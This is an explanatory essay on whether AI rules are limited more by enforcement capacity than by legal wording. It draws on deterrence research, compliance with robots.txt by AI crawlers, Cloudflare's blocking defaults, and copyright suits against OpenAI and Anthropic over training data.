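# How far enforcement capacity, rather than legal text, limits AI rules

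## What has to happen before a broken rule costs anything

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) include statutes, privacy regulations, export controls, licence terms and technical conventions with no legal force. How well people and companies follow them varies widely, and not only with their legal force. US export law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still take them there. Robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors may fetch, is only a request, yet many of the programs that read it comply.

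One explanation is enforcement capacity: the staff, money, legal powers, technical tools and access that let an enforcer find violations and penalize them. On this view, how well a rule works depends mostly on this capacity and much less on its wording. This hypothesis has serious rivals. People may obey a rule because they think it is right or because they fear for their reputation. A rule may also fail because its drafters left a loophole or because the officials in charge don't want to use it. Lawyers, economists and criminologists have argued over these explanations for more than a century, mostly about burglary, taxes and traffic tickets.

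The American jurist Roscoe Pound gave the problem its usual name in his 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action". It opens with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn tunneling to free Jim. Tom has read that prisoners always dig with knives, so the boys use knives until their hands blister, with little progress. Tom then asks for a knife, accepts a pickaxe and keeps digging. Pound thought that lawyers had long done the same, professing the old rule while doing something more convenient. As Decoux explains in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*, a French translation with a commentary, Pound blamed outdated legal thinking, overly rigid legislation, and slow, expensive courts and agencies. Most of the article concerns legal thinking, and the courts and agencies get only a few sentences. Later writers have used Pound's phrase for any gap between a rule and what people do. In that wider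 sense, slow and expensive courts and agencies become a much more important possible cause.

### The steps between a violation and a penalty

Breaking a rule does not by itself bring a penalty. Someone has to notice the violation and work out who committed it. An enforcer needs jurisdiction, the legal power to act against that person or company, and has to prove the case. A court or agency must then impose a sanction, and someone must collect it.

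*Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, describes the certainty of punishment as a product of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of arrest given an offence and the chance of prosecution given an arrest. Because these probabilities multiply, one low probability can make punishment unlikely even when the others are high. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

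| Step | What it takes | Visible violation | Hidden violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Conduct in public view, or access to records | 90% | 5% |
| Someone identifies the violator | A real name behind the account or shell company | 90% | 90% |
| An enforcer has jurisdiction | A violator, or the violator's assets, within legal reach | 90% | 90% |
| The enforcer proves the case | Evidence, and staff who understand it | 90% | 90% |
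| A court or agency imposes a sanction | The power to punish, and readiness to use it | 90% | 90% |
| Someone collects it | Money or property that the violator cannot hide | 90% | 90% |
| All six steps succeed | | 53% | 3% |

Even when every step works nine times in ten, the visible violation goes unpunished almost half the time. Better lawyers would hardly help with the hidden one, because making the last five steps certain would raise the overall chance of punishment only from 3% to 5%. Doubling the chance that someone notices, from 5% to 10%, would raise it to nearly 6%. Detectability, or how easily someone other than the violator can see the violation, is therefore important. It is low for a smuggled chip in an unmarked data centre and high for a fake video on a public website.

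The table leaves out consequences that arrive long before a sanction. Nagin notes that an arrest alone can bring censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, whatever a court later decides. A company under investigation pays lawyers and may lose customers before anyone has proved a violation. Violators with a reputation to lose therefore have more to fear than the chance of a formal penalty suggests.

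### When breaking a rule pays

Whether a 3% or a 53% chance of punishment is enough to deter a violation depends on what the violator stands to gain. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, reprinted from a 1968 article), assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. In this model, offenders differ from other people in the benefits and costs they face rather than in the kind of person they are.

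In its simplest form the model needs three quantities. Let g be the gain from breaking the rule, F the size of the punishment and p the probability of suffering it. A violator who escapes keeps g, and one who does not ends up with g − F. The average result is p(g − F) + (1 − p)g, which simplifies to g − pF. A purely self-interested actor who cares only about that average breaks the rule whenever

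g > p × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by p, the probability that the company has to pay it. Suppose that a company can gain $10 million by ignoring a rule, and that the fine is $50 million. Breaking the rule is then profitable on average only if p is below 20%. With the table's 53%, the expected penalty is about $27 million, so the company does better by complying. With 3%, it is about $1.5 million, so the company does better by breaking the rule, even though the fine is five times the gain.

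A legislature might respond by raising the fine, in this case to about $340 million. Becker recognized the appeal of this approach, since police, judges and investigators cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average penalty, halving p and doubling F leaves that average unchanged and saves money on enforcement. In the extreme case, the government would catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. Becker suggested that this pressure on budgets helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with low rates of capture.

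Becker named two of the argument's weak points. Judges and juries may be less willing to convict when F is higher, which can lower p. Offenders may also enjoy risk. If they do, they mind a small chance of a huge fine less than a large chance of a modest one with the same average, so cutting p and raising F in proportion leads to more offences. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment, as one would expect if offenders like risk.

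A further obstacle is that some people and firms cannot pay what they owe, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. The same holds for large firms that run larger risks, and Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. His model also predicts that under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays, those with few enough assets take no care at all.

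For the company above, the effective fine is F or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. If the firm has only $20 million, the $50 million fine works like a $20 million fine, and the probability of punishment must exceed 50% instead of 20% to deter the violation. If the owners have already taken out the $10 million gain and left $8 million in the firm, even certain punishment of the firm costs less than the violation earned. Raising the fine to a billion dollars changes neither result. The same limit applies to a violator whose assets are in a country that will not help collect the fine.

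In Shavell's analysis, the wording of a rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, a party that takes proper care escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. The incentive to take care is therefore stronger under negligence, and a party with limited assets may take proper care under that rule but too little under strict liability. Legislatures can also bar parties from an activity if they could not pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements may undesirably exclude some parties with low assets. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and to weaken it when they cannot, so this remedy also depends on monitoring.

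### Certainty and severity

Becker's formula gives p and F equal weight, but in the evidence on crime, p matters more. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary that draws on an earlier Nagin review, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment.

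Most of the evidence on severity comes from places where sentences jumped and little else changed. Florida's courts treat young people much more harshly from their eighteenth birthday, yet researchers found almost no drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. California's "three strikes" law had a somewhat larger effect. Offenders one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, though the cost of such sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

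Police presence has a clearer effect. Crime fell in Washington, D.C., during terrorism alerts, when the number of officers around the Mall rose by roughly half, according to anecdotal reports. In a randomized experiment, doubling patrols at places with many offences cut crime-related calls to the police by 6% to 13%.

Nagin adds that the certainty of being caught deters only if something unpleasant follows. An experiment with unpaid court fines showed this: debtors paid when they faced a short but nearly certain stay in jail. He also notes that the research is almost entirely about apprehension. It gives little guidance on whether a higher chance of conviction after arrest would deter as well, so an enforcer cannot assume that a percentage point gained at one step in the table deters as much as a point gained at another.

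Police also prevent many offences by being visible to would-be offenders, which Nagin calls acting as a sentinel. Arrest counts miss this effect because prevented offences produce no arrests. Similarly, when any regulator issues few penalties, it may be failing to catch violators or succeeding in deterring them.

These results may not fully apply to companies, because most of the studies concern street crime, often by young men acting on impulse. A large company with a legal department is probably closer to Becker's calculating offender than a car thief is. It may pay more attention to the size of a fine, but it also notices when p is close to zero.

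### The Danish tax experiment

The effect of detectability is hard to test because rules whose violations are easier to detect usually differ in other ways too. Income tax is a partial exception. Danish taxpayers owe tax on both wages and cash from a side business. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax office, so a return that misstates them conflicts with figures the office already has. For much self-employment income, however, the office has only what the taxpayer reports.

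*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Random selection matters because ordinary audits target returns that look suspicious, and so reveal little about everyone else. Few other areas of law have anything like these random audits, so nobody normally knows how many violations there are or what share of them is found (the detection rate).

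The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3% for income that third parties report and 37% for income that taxpayers report themselves. Since third parties report 95% of all income, these rates imply that Danes hide only about 2% of the total. The gap between the rates suggests that the total is low because most Danes have little opportunity to cheat, rather than because they are unusually honest. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022), who study small businesses in Italy, note that the undeclared share of income without third-party reports may well exceed 40% in both Italy and Denmark.

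This is the best single piece of evidence for the enforcement hypothesis, but people were not randomly assigned their type of income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in their attitude to tax, and they have more room for honest mistakes. The audits and letters were randomly assigned, and they raised the income that people reported themselves but made no difference to income that third parties reported, which answers part of that objection. Auditors also miss some cash, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

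A second qualification is that legal text can itself make violations easier to detect. The duty to pay tax was the same for both kinds of income, but employers and banks file their reports because a statute requires them to. Enforcement capacity and legal wording are therefore less separate than the hypothesis implies, and a well-chosen reporting duty may increase compliance more than a heavier penalty would.

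### Obedience without fear

Danish taxpayers also declared 63% of the income that nobody else reported. Some of that income left invoices for an auditor to find, and some people may have overestimated the risk of an audit. But fear of punishment, which is why people comply in Becker's model, seems unlikely to explain that much honesty on its own.

The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Obeying the Law in America*, argues that fear is a minor reason people obey the law. Tyler points to two other motives, morality (the sense that a law matches one's own view of right and wrong) and legitimacy (the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience). People who see an authority as legitimate follow its directives even when they do not expect to be caught. To test this, Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later, for a study published in 1990. Morality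 had the strongest influence on whether they obeyed everyday laws, followed by legitimacy and then the perceived risk of punishment, which still had some effect. Tyler also cites a review of research on drug use in which the perceived risk of punishment explained only about 5% of the variation between people.

Tyler argues that legitimacy depends heavily on fair procedure. At the time of one of the Chicago studies, traffic judges commonly dismissed cases when drivers came to court in person, reasoning that the trip was punishment enough. The drivers left with no fine and no record, but they were angry because they had wanted a hearing. Another study found that people who felt the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months, mostly with no officer in sight.

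These findings deserve weight, but they do not show that deterrence is unimportant. Surveys record only what people say about their own conduct. The risk of being caught can also matter a great deal and still explain little of the variation in behavior, if nearly everyone perceives the same risk. Almost all Danish employees know that the tax office has their wage figures, for example, so differences in perceived risk would explain little about which of them cheat. Finally, Tyler studied individuals rather than companies. A company has no conscience of its own, although its employees do, and they can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

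Legitimacy and reputation affect compliance differently when a violation can be hidden. Someone who believes in a rule keeps it even when nobody could find out. Someone protecting a reputation keeps it when outsiders can see who breaks it, so a rule without legal force can hold under that condition. For someone who fears only a fine, violations must be visible and an enforcer must also be able to complete every later step. If companies widely honour a request, that is evidence against the idea that legal penalties are necessary. It shows that detectability is unimportant only if companies also honour the request where nobody can check.

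### Capacity, will and text

Even where compliance depends on penalties, an agency may bring no cases because it can't, because it prefers not to, or because no rule covers the conduct. These causes can look identical from outside.

Nagin's review includes an example of lost enforcement capacity. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, although the law against it was no weaker than the month before. Fraud changed less than robbery, which depends on officers in the street to keep it down.

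Police in Cincinnati lost the will to enforce some laws in 2001. After an officer shot and killed an unarmed man, there were riots, a federal investigation and an indictment of the officer. Police responded by making fewer arrests for minor crimes, and crime rose substantially. The officers still had their jobs and legal powers, just as the Chicago traffic judges had the power to hear the cases they threw out.

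A gap in the text is a different problem, because more enforcement capacity can't fix it. Suppose a safety rule covers only companies above a certain revenue, and a company just below that threshold does what the rule forbids its larger competitors to do. An agency with unlimited money could document every detail and still have no case until someone changed the threshold.

In practice the causes overlap. An agency may lack staff because the politicians who fund it lack the will to enforce the rule. Vague wording can make each case so expensive to prove that the agency runs short of lawyers. The way to separate the causes is to find the step at which cases stop. If investigators cannot find violations or trace them to anyone, the likely cause is a lack of capacity. If an agency has strong evidence and money left in its budget but does not act, the cause is probably a lack of will. If it brings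 well-prepared cases and loses them on the meaning of a clause, the problem is the text.

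## Robots.txt: rules that websites set for AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and downloads what it finds. Since 1994 website owners have had a standard way to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The owner places robots.txt at the top level of the site, and a crawler that follows the protocol reads it before fetching anything else. A complete file can be as short as three lines:

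```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name programs run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the third, the owner asks them to stay away from the whole site, represented by the slash. An owner can also ask crawlers to avoid a single folder or pause between visits, and can address every crawler at once with an asterisk.

OpenAI runs a training crawler, GPTBot, which collects text for building AI models. Its page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, loads a web page when a user asks ChatGPT a question, and its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, builds the index behind ChatGPT's search feature. Other companies combine these jobs. Googlebot, for example, gathers pages for both Google's search results and AI training.

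Robots.txt is only a request, so a crawler can download a forbidden page as easily as a permitted one. Ignoring the file is not in itself unlawful, at least in the United States. Copying the page may still infringe copyright, and an EU code of practice for AI developers refers to robots.txt.

Many large websites use robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, even though crawlers can ignore the request. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tracked the robots.txt files of 40,455 popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12% to 14% of the largest sites and 8% to 10% of the rest named at least one AI crawler and asked it to stay off the entire site. After OpenAI announced its GPTBot crawler in August 2023, 484 sites removed restrictions on it, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Publishers could evidently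 lift the ban as part of a deal, though OpenAI may have been paying as much for protection from copyright suits as for access.

### The Duke experiment

Website owners can test whether crawlers follow robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) did so at Duke University in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They collected 40 days of logs from 36 university websites and found 130 bots that gave a recognizable name. On one busy site, they changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original file disallowed only three minor addresses. In the replacements, they first requested 30 seconds between page visits, then limited most bots to one section of the site, and finally banned them from all of it. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, kept their access throughout at the university's request.

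The researchers measured compliance with each rule differently. For the delay, they used the share of gaps between a bot's visits that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the single-section rule, they used the share of requests that went to permitted pages. Under the full ban, a bot may still read robots.txt, so they used the share of its requests that went to that file. A bot that requests only robots.txt scores 1, while one that reads it once and then downloads 99 pages scores 0.01.

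Average compliance fell from 0.618 for the 30-second delay to 0.314 for the single section and 0.261 for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. That may well be true, but the scoring exaggerates the fall, because a bot could comply with the delay by accident much more easily than with a full ban. A bot that came only once counted as respecting the delay, and many bots were waiting 30 seconds between visits before anyone asked them to.

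The averages also hide enormous differences between individual bots.

| Bot | Operator | Promise to comply | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| BrightEdge | BrightEdge | Yes | 1.000 | 0.284 | 0.000 |
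| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Headless Chrome | Anyone who runs it | Unknown | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

GPTBot and ClaudeBot stopped fetching pages when the ban appeared in robots.txt, a change far too large to be chance. Bytespider, which collects data for the Chinese company ByteDance, kept fetching pages much as before. So did headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are often used for scraping (downloading web content in bulk).

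Liu and colleagues, at UC San Diego and the University of Chicago, ran a similar test on their own sites and got much the same result for the big companies. They could observe eight of the 24 AI programs on their list, and all but Bytespider obeyed robots.txt. Outside that list, they found that most AI assistants' crawlers, including those of many smaller apps, ignored the file.

The two studies differ on Applebot, which obeyed robots.txt in the San Diego study but scored 0.043 in the Duke study. The wording of Duke's file may be the reason. Under Apple's published guidance, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Duke's file did this, and it let Googlebot in. If that explains the score, a bot can appear noncompliant in the logs because its operator and the site owner interpret the file differently.

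During the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened robots.txt, so the rule could not reach them. Several of these make link previews, the small summaries that appear when someone pastes a web address into a chat. Other bots check the file too rarely for a new rule to take effect quickly. Google's guideline is to check every 24 hours, but fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reliably checked the file again within a week.

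### Artists who cannot write the rule

Large publishers have staff who maintain their robots.txt files, but when Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of whom earn money from their work, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. When the researchers described a mechanism that would keep AI crawlers off artists' sites, over 97% wanted it. The team recruited through professional networks and social circles, so artists worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. But artists who care less are unlikely to know more about robots.txt.

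Of 38 artists who had heard of robots.txt and ran their own website, 27 had never used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine had no control over the file. The team also checked 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than 78% used one of eight hosting services, most of which do not let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace, the most popular, offers a setting that refuses AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

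Most of these artists had not set a rule that anyone could violate, so better detection would not help them. A hosting company could help them more by changing a default setting.

### When a user asks for the page

Page fetchers were among the programs that complied best with robots.txt at Duke in early 2025. AI assistants' fetchers made 1,126 requests under the full ban, nearly all for robots.txt itself. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI, the largest operator of such fetchers, removed the language about complying with robots.txt from its documentation for ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online marketing. The documentation now says that robots.txt rules may not apply because users start these visits.

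Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same position on its own fetcher. In March 2026, Google added an agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic, by contrast, stated in February 2026 that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page at a user's request. This position has some logic, since people who open a page in a browser have never had to consult robots.txt, and a fetcher arguably does the same thing on their behalf. But for the site owner, the difference is that the person reads the answer in a chat window and may never see the page or its advertisements. Clearer drafting would not settle this, because an owner who writes "ChatGPT-User" above "Disallow" has already made their wishes clear.

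The most widely quoted figures on whether AI bots obey robots.txt come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers. According to PPC Land, TollBit's report for the first half of 2026 found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that European sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached disallowed addresses on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. Digiday adds that bots ignored the instructions of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of North American sites.

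TollBit, which publishes *State of the Bots* (2026), has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells a paywall for bots and licensed access to publishers' content, and both products look more attractive when robots.txt is failing. It also defines a bypass broadly, as any request to a disallowed address, whatever the operator has said about its own compliance. The total therefore includes visits that OpenAI openly says it makes. Low counts can also mislead, because a request counts as a bypass only if the site has disallowed the bot. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% in North America.

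Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, based on more than 5,000 websites, reports 98.5% compliance with robots.txt. Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files automatically, so, unlike TollBit, it has an interest in showing high compliance. Both companies could be right, because Known Agents' figure covers every kind of bot, while TollBit's 15% covers page fetchers in Europe. The 15% is also not comparable with TollBit's earlier figures, which cover all AI bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%. That fourfold rise is better evidence of a trend, and it came before OpenAI changed its documentation.

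### The file in court

Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable, CNET and IGN, sued OpenAI, alleging that the GPTBot crawler had copied its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. One of its claims tried to give robots.txt legal force through the anti-circumvention rule of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US statute. The rule forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting it.

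Stein (2025), a federal judge in New York, dismissed that claim in *Opinion & Order* in December 2025, even assuming that everything Ziff Davis alleged was true. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor has to supply information or complete some process to get in. A crawler can load a page without doing either, so in Stein's view robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. Stein also held that circumvention requires some action that disables a barrier, so ignoring an instruction doesn't qualify.

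Ziff Davis had relied on a 2007 case in which a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt as an access control. That case concerned the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The file kept users from seeing the pages it excluded because the archive had chosen to follow it. Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of the file, but Stein refused in a second order.

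Ziff Davis lost because of how the judge read a clause, and enforcement capacity had little to do with it. The publisher had the money for lawyers and a named defendant within the court's jurisdiction. One district judge's reading does not bind other courts, and the motion did not cover Ziff Davis's main copyright claims against OpenAI, but for now the legal text is the obstacle to claims of this kind.

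Other plaintiffs have based their claims on stronger barriers. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It alleged that they had evaded Google's technical defences to take Reddit posts from Google's search results. Google sued SerpApi that December. Both suits invoke the anti-circumvention rule and concern systems meant to block automated visitors, which robots.txt does not do. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that a system "controls access" even though it lets in anyone with an ordinary browser.

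### Blocking at the network level

A website can also refuse a crawler's connection. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs servers that stand between websites and their visitors, and more than 20% of web domains use them. Such services check a visitor's stated name and internet address, and sometimes the technical details of its browser. They can answer an unwanted crawler with an error message, a puzzle or even fake pages. This makes Cloudflare a chokepoint, one of the few firms that an activity must pass through, so a rule can be applied there. Liu and colleagues found that such blocking protects sites better than robots.txt, although the lists of AI crawlers it relied on were incomplete.

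In July 2026 Cloudflare announced new defaults that would take effect on 15 September. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, explained that domains joining after that date would block training crawlers and page fetchers on pages with advertisements, but still allow search crawlers. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Cloudflare also planned that a crawler with several purposes would be subject to the strictest rule for any of those purposes. Because Googlebot crawls for both search and training, a site that refused training would have blocked it and could have disappeared from Google's search results.

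Cloudflare dropped that second plan. On 15 September, it introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026; for details, see Rijo, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, 2026). Under this setting, Cloudflare still blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It lets the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft keep fetching pages, but uses a line in robots.txt to ask these companies not to train on them. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour such requests. Microsoft aims to do so from early 2027.

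Owners can still block all three, but they would lose their place in search. Few seem likely to do so, since 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training and fewer than 1% refuse search crawlers. Cloudflare could have blocked Googlebot for every site that objected to training. It didn't because those sites depend on Google for visitors. As a result, the companies with the most popular search engines received only a request, while Cloudflare blocked their competitors.

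The compromise also makes violations harder to detect. A site's logs record whether Googlebot fetched a page, but not whether Google later used the page to train a model, so an owner who allows the visit has to rely on Google's word about training.

Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose readers even if they still allow search engines. PPC Land cites a study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The drop also appeared in data on people's browsing, so fewer bot visits cannot fully explain it. Digiday reports that AI apps supplied only 0.16% of external referrals to North American sites in early 2026, and 0.05% in Europe. At those rates, lost clicks from chatbots could not directly account for a 7% fall, so either blocking has some indirect effect or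 the estimate reflects other differences between the publishers.

### Named and anonymous crawlers

GPTBot and ClaudeBot complied with robots.txt in the Duke experiment, which is good evidence that a rule can work without legal penalties. Both bots identify themselves, and their operators had publicly promised to respect the file, so any website owner could have caught a violation by reading a server log. Concern for reputation explains their compliance well, but so do other motives. OpenAI was negotiating licences with publishers and defending itself against copyright suits, and ignoring publishers' instructions would have helped with neither. The companies may also have feared being blocked. Cloudflare now withdraws its "Verified" status from bots that abuse a site's stated preferences, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth". They announced this more than a year after the Duke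 experiment, so it cannot explain the bots' compliance.

Being identifiable does not ensure that a crawler obeys robots.txt. Bytespider identified itself at Duke and in San Diego and ignored the file in both places, and ByteDance had made no promise to obey it. ChatGPT-User became less compliant while remaining just as easy to identify. OpenAI had first withdrawn its promise to comply, so visiting a forbidden page no longer contradicted the company's statements. Reputation seems to hold well-known companies to commitments they have made, but it puts much less pressure on them to make a commitment, or to keep it in place once it becomes burdensome.

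Anonymous crawlers don't face even that pressure. Someone running a headless browser has no public reputation to protect. The score of 0.011 under the full ban is what one would expect if the risk of detection affects compliance, but it isn't proof, since people who choose such tools may have intended to ignore the rules from the start. Known bots made only about 42% of the visits in the Duke logs. The rest came from people and undeclared programs that the researchers could not fully separate, so nobody knows the compliance rate for crawlers as a whole.

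A program can also give a false name. Kim and colleagues looked for bots that sent at least 90% of their traffic from one network, and treated occasional visits from other networks as probably coming from impostors. They found signs of impersonation for 18 bots, usually on a small scale. For Googlebot, 33 of 9,103 visits were suspicious. The university's filters had probably blocked many impostors before their visits could be logged.

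Most websites have weaker filters. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Weak filters give scrapers a reason to hide. A company that announces its crawler can be named in robots.txt, blocked by Cloudflare and counted in TollBit's reports, while a competitor using an unmarked browser will often get the same pages unnoticed. Lee and Becker raise a related concern, arguing that newcomers have an incentive to be evasive to catch up when established search companies can gather training data with the crawlers that websites need.

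## Copyright suits over the books and images used in training

Website owners can check their server logs for crawlers, but book authors have no similar record because a company can download their work from a site they have never heard of. Copyright law forbids such copying unless an exception applies, and it relies mostly on copyright owners to sue. No regulator routinely inspects training data. If private lawsuits can still make AI companies comply, a rule can work without a public enforcer, and its wording may matter more than the enforcement hypothesis implies.

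### How training data comes to light

A trained model is a large file of numbers from which nobody can read a list of sources. Most developers keep their training data secret, but some have used collections published by others. Stability AI, a London company, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures from LAION, a public index of image links, so photographers could search the index for their own work.

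A model's output can also reveal its training data if it reproduces a passage too long to be a coincidence. Developers try to prevent such copying. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the AI company Anthropic placed software between its Claude models and their users so that no infringing text reached users. Such filters keep a chatbot from reproducing books, but they also hide evidence that an author could use in court.

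In the United States, a lawsuit can force an AI company to disclose its records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Authors can use discovery only if they already know enough to bring a plausible claim.

### The books in Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in California in August 2024. Their amended complaint discussed Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books whose creator had spoken about it publicly. Books3 turned out to be a small part of what Anthropic had copied.

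In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser say that Anthropic resisted discovery and then, just before the main briefs were due, revealed two more sources, the pirate libraries Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). This is one side's account, but the case clearly took a lot of work. The parties litigated 17 discovery disputes and held 20 depositions, and Anthropic produced more than two million pages.

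Anthropic's internal documents showed that a co-founder had downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen in 2021, and that the company took at least two million more from PiLiMi in 2022. When PiLiMi became available, the co-founder messaged colleagues "just in time!" and one replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate site that PiLiMi had copied. The *Order on Class Certification* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes both messages. Without access to the company's records, the authors suing it would have had little chance of finding them.

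Anthropic's defence was fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use because it was highly "transformative", since the models produced new text and gave users no copies of the authors' books. He also held that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed. But he ruled that fair use did not cover downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them indefinitely in a general library, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

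On this reasoning, Anthropic could have bought every book, trained on all of them and owed the authors nothing more. Its liability under the legal text depended on how it got the books.

Secrecy also hurt Anthropic's defence. The company argued that it had needed the pirated copies for training, but it resisted putting on record which copies it had trained on and took back a spreadsheet it had already produced. A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it, so Alsup held the gaps against Anthropic. The burden of proof put the company at a disadvantage for hiding evidence, but only after the authors had sued and got far enough to ask for that evidence.

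### Damages for each book

US copyright law lets owners claim statutory damages instead of proving what they lost. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the use was fair. To qualify, the owner must have registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publication.

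Few authors could afford to fight Anthropic for an award of $750. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three writers to represent everyone with a qualifying book from LibGen or PiLiMi, reasoning that there would probably be no lawsuit otherwise. Anthropic objected that finding the owners of millions of books would be a nightmare. But it had downloaded catalogues with both collections and used the ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify books, for its own work. The authors' lawyers could match these numbers to copyright registrations. Alsup also ordered Anthropic to supply the titles, authors and ISBNs of the pirated books by 1 August (Publishers Weekly, 2025).

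Judge Alsup left Books3 out of the class because it had no catalogue, only filenames, some as uninformative as "math". Books3, the collection cited in the authors' amended complaint, therefore added nothing to the settlement, which was based entirely on the two libraries that Anthropic revealed during discovery.

The final list contained 482,460 works. Multiplying that number by the amounts in the statute gives the company's exposure.

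| Outcome | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, if Anthropic reasonably believed its use was fair | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement cost four times the ordinary minimum, which is also the most common award in copyright cases. Anthropic would have had little reason to pay that much if it had mainly been worried about the minimum. But even a 2.1% chance of the maximum has an expected cost of $1.5 billion. Anthropic's own estimate was $750 billion, based on $150,000 for each of five million books. Claude's annual revenue was over $1 billion, according to the *Order on Fair Use*.

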